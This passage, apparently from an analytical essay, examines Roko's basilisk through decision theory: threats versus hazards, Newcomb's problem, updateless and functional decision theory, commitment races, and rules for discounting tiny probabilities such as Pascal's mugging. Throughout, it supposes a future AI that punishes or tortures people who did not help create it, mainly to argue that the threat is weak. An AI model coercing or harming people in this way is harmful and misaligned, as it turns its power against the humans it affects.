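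The cautious rule, which judges each option by its least favourable credences, favoured contributing in the original matrix. With opposed scenarios, the worst case is an expected loss of 1,500,001 for contributing and 1,500,000 for abstaining, so the rule favours abstaining by one unit. If the upper limit for $p_1$ were 1.6 in a billion instead of 1.5, the rule would favour contributing by 99,999. The rule therefore needs precise limits on the range of credences, and these are no easier to supply than precise credences.

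Imprecise credences can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with AI. Buying fire insurance might please one future AI and anger another. If the household's credences about this are also imprecise, the possible gains and losses far outweigh the ordinary benefit of the policy, and the permissive rule allows the household either to buy it or not. Hiller and Hasan's exact symmetry is easier to accept here, because nobody has offered any reason to connect fire insurance with the wishes of one AI over another. The basilisk argument does include a reason, however weak, so anyone who accepts exact symmetry for fire insurance still has to answer that reason before accepting it for the basilisk.

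## When the harm is a threat meant to influence the reasoner

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of punishment, like the chance of a house fire. But a basilisk would have a reason to punish people only if the prospect of punishment could change what they do. Someone who never gives in to threats might therefore be much safer than the matrix implies.

### Hazards and threats

A threat is a harm that someone plans because the prospect of it might influence the victim, so its probability can depend on how the victim reasons. Kidnappers, for example, prefer families who pay ransoms. A hazard, such as lightning, is a harm whose probability does not depend on how its possible victims reason.

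Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, similarly distinguish a lesion from a predictor. In a standard philosophical example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Refusing a cigarette is then pointless, because it doesn't change whether the person has the lesion. A predictor, however, studies how a person decides and acts on the result, so what it does depends on what kind of decision the person would make.

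One way to tell a threat from a hazard is to ask whether the harm would still come to someone known never to give in. A bank will repossess the house even of a borrower known for ignoring its letters, because it gets its money back that way. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit called an announcement like the bank's a warning. Carrying out a warning is bad only for the person who receives it. Carrying out a threat is also bad for the person who made it, so a reputation for refusing to give in discourages threats.

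The basilisk matrix treats the AI as a hazard because it uses the same probability of punishment for people who would give in to threats and people who never would.

### Why an AI might not bother

Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and cannot make anyone in the past donate more, because the threat has already worked or failed. An AI that wanted to save lives would seem to do better by spending those resources on saving lives.

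People sometimes carry out threats for the sake of their reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion more or less likely, says that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible and can earn a mafia member respect. It says these reputational effects are probably still bad for the threatener in most cases, though this is far from clear. Reputation would matter even less to the AI Roko imagined, which would be too powerful to need anyone to fear it.

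Roko's argument therefore requires an AI that would punish people even though, by then, punishing them would achieve nothing. Whether a rational agent could do this depends on how one resolves a dispute in decision theory that began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already left.

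People who take only box B receive $990,000 on average. People who take both receive $11,000:

$$0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000, \qquad 0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

However, the money is already in place, so a player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one who takes only box B, whatever box B contains. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only box B.

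According to causal decision theory, the standard account among academics, people should choose the act that causes the best results. Its followers take both boxes because their choice cannot cause money to appear in box B. They admit that people who take one box end up richer, but say the predictor is rewarding irrational behaviour.

An AI that followed causal decision theory would not carry out the basilisk's threat, because punishing people could not change what they had already donated. People who follow the theory take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, since their choice cannot change what is already in box B.

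### Agents who would carry out the threat

Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory partly because he doubted that two perfectly rational people would have to betray each other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a woman and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and reason identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

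A follower of causal decision theory defects, since defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. But the twin reasons identically and defects too, so each gets $1,000. A follower of timeless decision theory considers what would happen if their own reasoning led to cooperation. The twin would then cooperate too, so both should cooperate. The same reasoning favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has in effect already run through the player's reasoning.

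Followers of updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, choose the policy that looks best before they have observed anything, and then stick to it. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every observation they might make.

This matters when both boxes are transparent. A player who sees $1,000,000 in box B can take both boxes and get another $1,000 without losing the million. But the predictor fills box B only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. A policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000, and a policy of taking it about $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a later relative of the timeless and updateless theories, also recommends leaving the $1,000.

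An AI deciding whether to punish people is like the player with transparent boxes in that it can already see when it was built and who helped. If it reasons in the updateless way, it might still carry out the punishment, just as an updateless player would leave the $1,000, because a policy of punishing could have led people to build it sooner.

An AI that began with causal decision theory would probably not arrive at this policy by improving itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that such an agent would change how it decides so as to do well against future predictors, but would see no benefit in changing how it responds to predictions made before the change. Every prediction that matters to the basilisk comes before the AI exists, so the AI's designers would probably have to give it the unusual decision theory from the start.

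### What the donor has to know

In the basilisk argument, the AI is the player and the donor is the predictor. A donor in 2010 has to predict whether a superintelligence will punish people, and the AI has a reason to punish them only if that prediction depends on what the AI will do.

Let $G$ be the value to the AI of the help it gets when a person expects punishment, and $k$ the cost of carrying out the punishment. Let $d$ be the amount by which the chance that the person expects punishment is higher if the AI really would punish than if it wouldn't. Punishing is worthwhile as a policy only if

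$$dG > k.$$

Newcomb's problem fits the same formula, with $G = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}000$. Taking one box is better if $d$ is above 0.001, which only requires the predictor to be right more than 50.05% of the time. A donor would not need to be a very accurate predictor either, if punishment took few resources and help were valuable.

But if the donor would expect punishment just as much whatever the AI was going to do, $d$ is zero. This is a serious problem for the argument, because Roko wrote the post without access to any future AI's program. He would presumably have written the same post, and frightened the same readers, even if every future AI were going to be merciful.

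Yudkowsky made a version of this objection in 2014. He doubted that anyone, including himself, knew enough to expose themselves to blackmail by a future AI, even if they tried. Two AIs that wanted to cooperate might go to great lengths to understand each other, but a person has no reason to make that effort for a blackmailer.

Yudkowsky added that the best outcome for the AI would be for people to believe the threat and help, without the AI using resources to punish anyone. To rule this out, donors would have to distinguish an AI that really punishes people from one that people merely expect to punish them. He also said there were further obstacles that he would not describe, in case someone found a way round them. Readers can't assess those, but the two objections he published don't depend on them.

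Horosphere replied that a person doesn't need to understand most of a superintelligence, because the argument for punishing people is simple and a human can follow the same few steps as the AI. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only a detailed simulation would be enough. But a superintelligence could follow those steps and then find a reason to reject the conclusion, and a person who understands only the simple argument can't tell whether it would.

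### A policy of refusing

Suppose a person adopts a general policy about threats before knowing whether they will receive one. Let $t$ be the chance that someone threatens them if they are the kind of person who yields, and $c$ the cost of yielding. Let $s$ be the chance that someone punishes them if they are the kind of person who refuses. If yielding always brings safety, the expected loss is $tc$ for yielding and $sL$ for refusing. Refusing is therefore better when

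$$sL < tc.$$

For example, let $t$ be 1 in 1,000, $c$ be 1 and $s$ be one in a trillion:

| Size of the threatened loss, $L$ | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from yielding | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | Refuse |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | Equal |
| 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.001 | Yield |

A policy of refusing can make $s$ extremely small, since few people would bother to threaten someone who never gives in. But unless $s$ is exactly zero, a large enough $L$ still makes yielding better.

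Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a more ordinary crime. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment can stop it. The blackmailer therefore runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

If her predictions are perfect, a person who would refuse never receives a demand. Suppose instead that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while being someone who pays costs $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim should refuse even with the letter in hand and the program already running. Refusing stops being the better policy once the error rate rises above 0.1%. (They give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which the victim should pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

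An error rate of 0.09% is low enough here because the damage is only a thousand times the payment. If the program threatened a loss of $1 trillion, the error rate would have to be below one in a billion. Chivers's version of the basilisk threatens a loss of about 365 billion units, counting each day of torture as one unit. With $t$ still at 1 in 1,000, refusing is better only if $s$ is below about 1 in 365 trillion.

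For someone who has already read Roko's argument and is disposed to give in, $t$ is effectively 1, because they will pay $c$ for certain. That raises the break-even loss in the table from a billion to a trillion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the strongest effect of giving in is to encourage other people to extort you too, so $tc$ should include later demands. Roko's demand limits these later losses, however, because someone who has given away all their disposable income has little left to give.

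A larger punishment might also lower $s$. Simulating a billion years of torture takes more resources than simulating a day of it, so the AI would gain more by not carrying it out. Refusing would be safe against threats of every size if $s$ started low enough and fell at least as fast as $L$ grew. Priors have to meet the same condition to defeat Pascal's mugging, but here the resources needed for larger punishments give some reason to expect it to hold.

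### Giving in some of the time

A person's policy can fall somewhere between always yielding and always refusing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first demands $6. Yudkowsky proposes that the second player accept with a probability just under 5/6. The first player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so demanding $6 is no better than asking for a fair share. The second player still gets about $3.33 on average, instead of nothing. For a demand of $9, the probability of accepting falls to just under 5/9.

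The same method works for some threats. Suppose a threatener gains 5 if the victim gives in, loses 100 by carrying out the threat, and would have gained 2 from a fair agreement. If the victim gives in 97% of the time and the threat is carried out otherwise, the threatener gets only 1.85 on average, which is less than the fair agreement would have given. The victim avoids the harm 97% of the time without making the threat profitable.

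This helps much less against the basilisk, because a superintelligence would lose very little by punishing one person. Suppose the AI gains 1,000 units of value from a person's contribution and loses 1 by punishing them. To make the threat a net loss for the AI, the person would have to give in less than once in 1,001 cases, which would leave them almost as exposed to punishment as someone who always refused. The method removes the AI's incentive to threaten people, but it can't protect them from an AI that punishes them anyway.

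### Punishers who ignore the policy

Some punishers might not care whether their victims give in. A group of people could build an AI to punish those who hadn't helped, perhaps because the group feared the basilisk themselves. That AI would be a hazard to everyone else, and refusing to yield would not make it less likely to punish them.

Followers of updateless or functional decision theory refuse blackmail only when refusing makes such threats less likely, so they would not refuse here. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a commenter considers boulders that roll towards people whatever those people tend to do. Followers of these theories would get out of the way. Someone who invokes the theories against the basilisk therefore still has to estimate how likely a punisher of this kind is, and that estimate puts a lower limit on $s$.

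A threatener could also try to become this kind of punisher on purpose. If people refuse threats to discourage threateners, a threatener might commit in advance to punish anyone who refuses. The potential victims could respond by committing even earlier to refuse. People on LessWrong call this a commitment race. Each side wants to commit before it thinks about the other side's commitment, and if both succeed, the threatener carries out the punishment and nobody gains.

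Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such races, using something like the probabilities in the ultimatum game. Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and Yudkowsky has agreed that he can't derive one from first principles. An April 2025 LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), proposed that each side could avoid the problem by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author now claims only that the method might stop a small clash between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

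### Committing too late

Another difficulty is that people usually think about their policy on threats only after they hear of one. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once the virus is out, the AI can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the researcher is sure that the AI would pay.

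An AI that follows causal decision theory would commit to refusing before the researcher obtains a copy of its program. Afterward, it would see no benefit in committing, because the researcher's prediction depends on the copy and the AI thinks its own choice can't affect what the copy does. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid a change that would make it refuse. An updateless AI would commit to refusing even after the researcher has the copy, because the copy would reason the same way and the researcher would foresee this.

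Horosphere worried that people who have thought hard about the basilisk are in the late AI's position and may be too late to commit to ignoring it. But nobody has yet copied their minds or built the AI that would judge them. A future AI that searched the records would find their later refusal along with their earlier fear. Lateness is therefore a weaker objection here than in the stock-market example. Lateness would matter more if the AI counted only how people first reacted, but Roko's argument gives no reason to expect that.

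People also disagree about what someone should do if their policy of ignoring threats fails. Parfit imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The victim ends this slavery by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. One day the bully forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die.

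Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut when refusing was certain to be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that refusing was rational too, because it is part of the best policy. Someone who agrees with Parfit can still train themselves to ignore the basilisk, but they can't use the benefits of that training to show that a person certain of punishment should refuse to contribute. Nobody is certain of punishment in the basilisk case, since no AI has made a demand.

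### No proof in either direction

Nobody has formally proved that timeless or updateless decision theory resists blackmail in general, or that these theories give in to it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the main obstacle is that updateless decision theory has no fully satisfactory formal version. To compare policies, an agent has to work out what would happen if its program produced an answer that it does not in fact produce. Mathematicians have no agreed way to reason about such logical impossibilities.

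One partial version searches for mathematical proofs that a policy leads to a given result, starting with the best result. In the stock-market example, it finds a proof that refusing leads to no blackmail, so it refuses. But it needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists, and it has trouble when results depend on chance. It therefore helps little with the case that matters most here, where $s$ is tiny but not zero.

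Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game in which this version does badly. A human and an updateless AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand the AI but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so the human writes 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1.

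The AI loses because it adapts to an opponent who will not adapt to it. Updateless reasoning alone may therefore not protect someone from a stubborn blackmailer. In the basilisk's case, however, the human could just as easily be the stubborn player. A person who ignores the threat without thinking much about it resembles the player who writes 9, and an AI that predicts this would gain nothing by threatening them.

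### The game among possible contributors

A reader might refuse to help the basilisk and still worry that other people will give in. Horosphere argued that people who know about the basilisk therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off ignoring it, but anyone who ignores it while others help risks a terrible punishment, so each of them helps.

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for each person whatever the others do. That was true of the twins, who could each add $1,000 by defecting if they ignored the link between their choices. To see whether it is true of the basilisk, suppose that ten people know the argument and that the AI comes into existence only if at least six of them contribute. Contributing costs 1, the AI punishes everyone who didn't contribute with a loss of 1,000, and it brings no other benefits or harms. One person's payoffs are then:

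| Number of the other nine who contribute | Abstain | Contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 to 9 | −1,000 | −1 |

If nobody else contributes, a lone contributor loses 1 and achieves nothing, so everyone prefers to abstain. If everyone else contributes, the AI will exist anyway and abstaining means losing 1,000 instead of 1, so everyone prefers to contribute. Because universal abstention and universal contribution are both stable, this is a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma. If exactly five others contribute, a sixth person who contributes would bring about the AI that threatens them.

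All ten people prefer universal abstention because they lose nothing under it. That preference could change if the AI also benefited the people it spared. If the benefit were worth 5 to each of them, universal contribution would leave everyone with 4, compared with 0 under universal abstention. Universal abstention would still be stable, since no one could bring about the AI alone.

Whether to abstain depends on what a person expects the others to do. With these payoffs, contributing is better if the chance that at least six others contribute is above 1 in 1,000. If the nine others decide independently, that requires each to have about a 16% chance of contributing. A punishment of 1,000,000 lowers the required chance of at least six contributing to one in a million, but each of the others would still need about a 5% chance of contributing.

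Assuming that people decide independently may be too optimistic, because the same frightening argument could persuade many of them at once. Even a small chance of a general panic might then make contributing look better. A large enough $L$ can therefore end universal abstention, just as it can overturn a policy of refusing. But this happens only if people suspect that others will contribute, and they can reduce that suspicion by making it plain that they don't intend to help.

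Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game with a reward instead of a punishment. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Followers of causal decision theory will not vote unless they already expect the other nine to vote. Followers of functional decision theory who know that they all reason alike will vote, because each sees that the others will reach the same conclusion.

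If the ten people who know about the basilisk reasoned alike in this way, they would compare everyone contributing with everyone abstaining. In the version without benefits, they would all abstain and nobody would build the AI. The kind of reasoning that might lead an AI to carry out its threat would also help people ignore the threat together. Real readers are much less alike, and a few may panic. But they would create the basilisk only if there were enough of them to build it, or if other people were going to build it for their own reasons.

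## Decision rules that limit tiny probabilities, and what they cost

A person could accept every number in the basilisk calculation and still refuse to contribute because they reject the rule for combining the numbers. Philosophers have proposed several rules that give tiny probabilities less influence than expected value does. Following any of these rules leads to strange choices in some cases, and philosophers disagree about whether those choices are worse than giving up one's income to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk.

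### Four other rules

A floor on utility limits how much any loss can count. If the floor is $-F$, the value of an option $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,\max\{u(a,s),\,-F\}.$$

If a decision rule counts no loss as worse than $F$, a chance $p$ of losing any amount counts for at most $pF$. When $F$ is one million units, it is never worth losing 1 unit to avoid a threat less likely than one in a million. In a smoother version, a loss of $L$ counts as $F(1-e^{-L/F})$, which gradually approaches $F$ as $L$ grows.

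A probability cut-off removes improbable states from the sum and leaves the utilities alone:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s:\,P(s)\ge t} P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

In an early eighteenth-century letter, Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus suggested treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton named this Nicolausian discounting and defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor for no good reason.

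Maximin ignores probabilities altogether. It judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and recommends the option for which $\min_s u(a,s)$ is highest.

Tarsney proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. Option $a$ stochastically dominates option $b$ if

$$P(a \ge x) \ge P(b \ge x)\ \text{ for every payoff } x,$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one $x$. In other words, whatever result a person hopes to reach, $a$ gives them at least as good a chance of reaching it. People must not choose a dominated option, but they may choose any other.

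By itself, this rule is so permissive that it does not require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. It becomes much stricter when people are unsure about everything else that matters to them, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. In one of his examples, a gamble causes one death with probability 1/2 and saves two lives with probability $p$, so its expected value is positive if $p$ is above 0.25. Suppose the person is 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within a range as wide as 1,000 lives. The gamble dominates doing nothing if $p$ is above about 0.252, because small gains and losses only shift a wide distribution slightly to one side. But if the gamble could save 2,000 lives, its expected value would be positive if $p$ were above 0.00025, while it would dominate doing nothing only if $p$ were above about 0.003.

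The same method works for the original basilisk matrix. Let $p$ be the credence that someone builds the AI and it punishes people, and let $B$ be the uncertain value of everything else. Contributing dominates abstaining if, for every $x$,

$$p\,P(x-1\le B<x+L)\;\ge\;(1-p)\,P(x\le B<x+1),$$

with strict inequality somewhere. The left side is the chance that contributing lifts the total to at least $x$ when abstaining would have left it lower, and the right side is the chance of the reverse.

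The table below uses a floor of minus a million and a cut-off of one in a million. For stochastic dominance, $B$ has a Laplace distribution, which falls away exponentially on both sides of its peak. The person is 95% sure that $B$ lies within about 30,000 units of that peak.

| Rule | $p$ = 1/500, $L$ = 1,000 | $p$ = 1/500, $L$ = a trillion | $p$ = 1 in a billion, $L$ = 1,000 | $p$ = 1 in a billion, $L$ = a trillion |
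|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Contribute | Contribute | Abstain | Contribute |
| Floor on utility | Contribute | Contribute | Abstain | Abstain |
| Probability cut-off | Contribute | Contribute | Abstain | Abstain |
| Maximin | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute |
| Stochastic dominance | Contribute | Contribute | Abstain | Either |

None of these rules helps someone who accepts Roko's figure of 1 in 500. At one in a billion, both the floor and the cut-off allow people to keep their money, even when the threatened loss is a trillion units. The two rules differ when the precaution is cheap. Suppose Roko's lottery ticket costs a ten-thousandth of a unit and guarantees safety. At one in a billion, the ticket is worth buying under the floor, because the capped loss still has an expected value of a thousandth of a unit, but it is a waste of money under the cut-off.

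Under maximin, a person should contribute even at odds of $10^{30}$ to 1 against the threatened loss, because the worst result of contributing is −1 and the worst result of abstaining is $-L$. The household from the insurance example should likewise pay up to 200,000 to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 200,000. Adding an equally harsh AI that punishes contributors reverses the recommendation, however unlikely that AI is, because the worst result of contributing is then worse than the worst result of abstaining. Under maximin, the decision therefore depends entirely on which scenarios the person remembers to list.

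Stochastic dominance stays close to expected value for moderate threats. At $L$ = 1,000 it requires contributing above a credence of about 1 in 950, compared with 1 in 1,002 for expected value. For a threat of a trillion it requires contributing only above about 1 in 10,000, and making the threat larger hardly changes this threshold. The threshold depends on the amount of background uncertainty. If a day of torture counts as 1 unit, 30,000 units is 82 years of torture, which is a lot of uncertainty about one life but very little about the whole world. Someone who cared about everyone's welfare might have hundreds of thousands of times as much background uncertainty, and would then have to contribute in the last column too.

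### One hundred times worse, 1% less likely

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every way of ranking risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. In their main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to swap the ticket for one that gives ten times as many years but has only 99.9% of the previous chance of working. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of surviving.

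Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same reasoning applies to suffering. The first prospect is a year of torture for certain. Each later prospect makes the torture last 100 times as long as the one before and multiplies its probability by 0.99.

| Step | Length of torture in years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.98 |
| 100 | $10^{200}$ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | $10^{2000}$ | about 1 in 23,000 |
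| 2,000 | $10^{4000}$ | about 2 in a billion |

Every step seems to make things worse. If every step does, and "worse than" is transitive, then a 2 in a billion chance of $10^{4000}$ years of torture is worse than a year of torture for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at least one step doesn't make things worse, or that "worse than" isn't transitive.

Fanaticism about losses is the view that for any loss $x$ and any probability $p$ above zero, there is a finite loss $y$ such that a chance $p$ of losing $y$ is worse than losing $x$ for certain. Timidity is the view that at some point no increase in the loss can make up for a slight fall in its probability.

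Expected value with unlimited losses is fanatical, and so is maximin. Limiting losses or ignoring tiny probabilities leads to timidity instead, as shown by a sequence of gambles in which each step multiplies the years of torture by 100 and their probability by 0.99. If losses are capped at the badness of a million years of torture, a person becomes timid at the fourth step, preferring a 96.06% chance of 100 million years to a 97.03% chance of one million. If probabilities below one in a million are ignored, this happens at step 1,375, where a chance of $10^{2750}$ years of torture counts for nothing. Tarsney's rule is more mildly timid, since it eventually stops requiring people to prefer the earlier step.

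Giving up transitivity lets a person agree that each step is worse than the one before while denying that the last is worse than the first. If they also think the last is better than the first, they can be exploited. They would pay to move from step 2,000 to step 1,999, and so on down to the certain year of torture, then pay again to return to step 2,000. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their paradox should make people somewhat more willing to consider doing so.

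Their case against fanaticism uses a gamble like the St Petersburg game, but does not assume that people maximise expected value. Take any loss $x_0$. A fanatic must accept that there is some $x_1$ such that a half chance of losing $x_1$ is worse than losing $x_0$ for certain, some $x_2$ such that a quarter chance of losing $x_2$ is worse than losing $x_1$ for certain, and so on. A gamble with a $1/2^n$ chance of losing $x_n$, for every $n \geq 1$, is then worse than each of the losses it could produce. A fanatic would therefore pay to replace the gamble with any one of those losses, even though the gamble itself would produce one of them.

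Beckstead and Thomas also argue that fanaticism is hard to contain. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is right, and each theory ranks options by the expected value of its own utility function $u_i$. If the person maximises expected utility too, and prefers whatever all the theories agree is better, their overall utility function must be

$$u=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2+\cdots+\alpha_nu_n$$

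with positive weights. If one of the theories has no floor, then barring an exact cancellation between theories, neither does $u$. So a person who gives even slight credence to a fanatical theory becomes a fanatic. They could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most credible, but they would then have to ignore every other theory completely.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument against timidity applies equally to deaths and to lives saved. It starts with a 10% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A timid theory might say that no accident with a 9.9% chance could be worse. The first change makes the accident ten times as deadly, but if it happens, there is a 1% chance that it partly fails and kills only 999. This is clearly worse than before. Each later change multiplies the full death toll by ten again and lowers the partial toll by one. After 1,000 changes, there is a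 9.9% chance of $10^{1003}$ deaths and otherwise no deaths. If each change made things worse, the timid theory is wrong.

This is harder to resist than the torture sequence, because each change spares at most one person, and only in an unlikely case. A defender of a floor can say which change they reject, but they then have to say that a 0.1% chance of sparing one person is worth a 9.9% chance of killing ten times as many people.

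### Indifference near the floor

If someone caps how bad an outcome can be at the badness of a million days of torture, a billion days is no worse to them than a million. They would also rather face a 50% chance of a trillion days than 600,000 days for certain. With a smoother limit, which badness approaches but never reaches, extra suffering always makes an outcome worse, but a trivial benefit can outweigh an enormous amount of it.

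Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with two options that depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{10}$ people suffer for a year | 1 person has one enjoyable day |
| B | $10^{80}$ people suffer for a year | 1 person has two enjoyable days |

If the suffering of $10^{10}$ people is close enough to the lower limit on utility, B ranks higher. Beckstead and Thomas think this is even less plausible than the extreme caution that an upper limit on utility produces for gains, because seeking risks usually seems more unreasonable than avoiding them.

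It is difficult to find a floor low enough to avoid the problems above but high enough to dismiss the mugger's threat. To dismiss all one-in-a-billion threats when the precaution itself means a loss of 1, people need a floor no lower than about minus a billion. If they chose minus $10^{20}$ to avoid those problems, a one-in-a-billion threat could still have an expected loss of 100 billion.

A floor on the total value of the world causes another problem. Terrible suffering in the distant past, or in another galaxy, could bring the total so close to the floor that a famine today would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this dependence on remote events deeply implausible. They allow that their objection may be weaker when only one person's good is at stake. It isn't obviously absurd for someone's past suffering to affect how much further suffering matters to them.

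### How to divide the possibilities

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off can depend on how finely a person divides it. If someone splits a 1 in 500 chance of Roko's punishment evenly among the days in a century on which it could begin, each day's chance is about 1 in 18 million. A cut-off of one in a million then excludes every day, and so the whole risk.

To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting. An outcome falls in the lower tail if the chance of that outcome or anything worse is at most some threshold $\varepsilon$, and in the upper tail if the chance of that outcome or anything better is at most $\varepsilon$. People compare options by the expected value of the outcomes between the tails, and consider the tails only to break ties. The chance of a punishment at least as bad as Roko's is 1 in 500 on any list of dates, so dividing the punishment by date no longer causes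 it to be ignored.

However, tail discounting is extremely sensitive to small differences in probability near its threshold. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, $10^{80}$ people suffering for a year with a probability just below the threshold is no worse than one person suffering for an hour with a probability one part in a trillion higher. Cibinel (2023) argues more generally in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to fanatical advice or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

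Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, says that people who exclude a possible state of the world from a decision become indifferent to how likely it is and how bad it would be. They will also refuse any bet on it, even one that offers a fortune for a penny.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith has argued that people may ignore very small probabilities because no one can calculate with perfect precision. Since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he reasons, they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes within some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), replies that this rule would need its own margin of error. If people may ignore anything below $\varepsilon$, they may ignore anything below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually everything. Smith could say that the margin applies only once, but he would have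 to explain why people need less tolerance for mistakes at $\varepsilon$ than at zero.

### Small risks that add up

Ignoring many small risks one by one can mean ignoring a large combined risk. If 10,000 different scenarios each have a probability of one in 2 million, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 1 in 200. Yet each scenario falls below a cut-off of one in a million, so all of them would be ignored. Defenders can answer that people should add up similar harms before applying the cut-off, or apply it to a policy for their whole life instead of a single act. This is sensible, but the result then depends on what counts as similar and on how many future choices belong to the same policy.

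The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that cut-offs also expose people to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone worse off whatever happens. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an emergency in which a person would lose 1 unit. Beforehand, a trader offers to replace that loss with a 1 in 100,000 chance, if the emergency happens, of losing a billion units. The overall chance of the huge loss is 1 in 100 million. A person with a cut-off of one in a million ignores that chance, so they pay a small fee for the exchange. If the emergency happens, the chance of the huge loss rises to 1 in 100,000, which is above the cut-off, so they pay another fee to change back. They then face the original loss and have paid two fees, and if the emergency never happens, they have still paid the first fee and gained nothing.

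Someone who foresaw this would refuse the first trade, knowing they would later reverse it. But before the emergency they would still pay to remove the option of changing back, even though changing back is the safer choice. Alternatively, they could stick to their original plan and refuse to change back. They would then run a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a billion units to save 1, only because the risk had looked smaller earlier.

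Kosonen's essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* notes that fanatics are also open to money pumps, because they would pay to swap a St Petersburg-style gamble for any one of the losses it could produce. Money pumps therefore give no clear reason to prefer fanaticism to a cut-off, although the pump against fanatics needs infinitely many possible outcomes and the one against cut-offs needs only a few.

### Two pounds to save humanity

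*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugging in a pub that is a useful test because the mugger asks for so little money. The mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and asks him to buy a pint. The brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep its laboratory's electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and thinks that if it is real, there is a one in a million chance that buying the pint would prevent the deaths.

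The chance that buying a pint saves humanity is therefore one in a quadrillion. The mugger cites estimates that ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause. Even if the chance of that is 99%, buying the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days, as the mugger assumes. The mugger says 200 days, apparently by mistake, and Pascal buys the pint.

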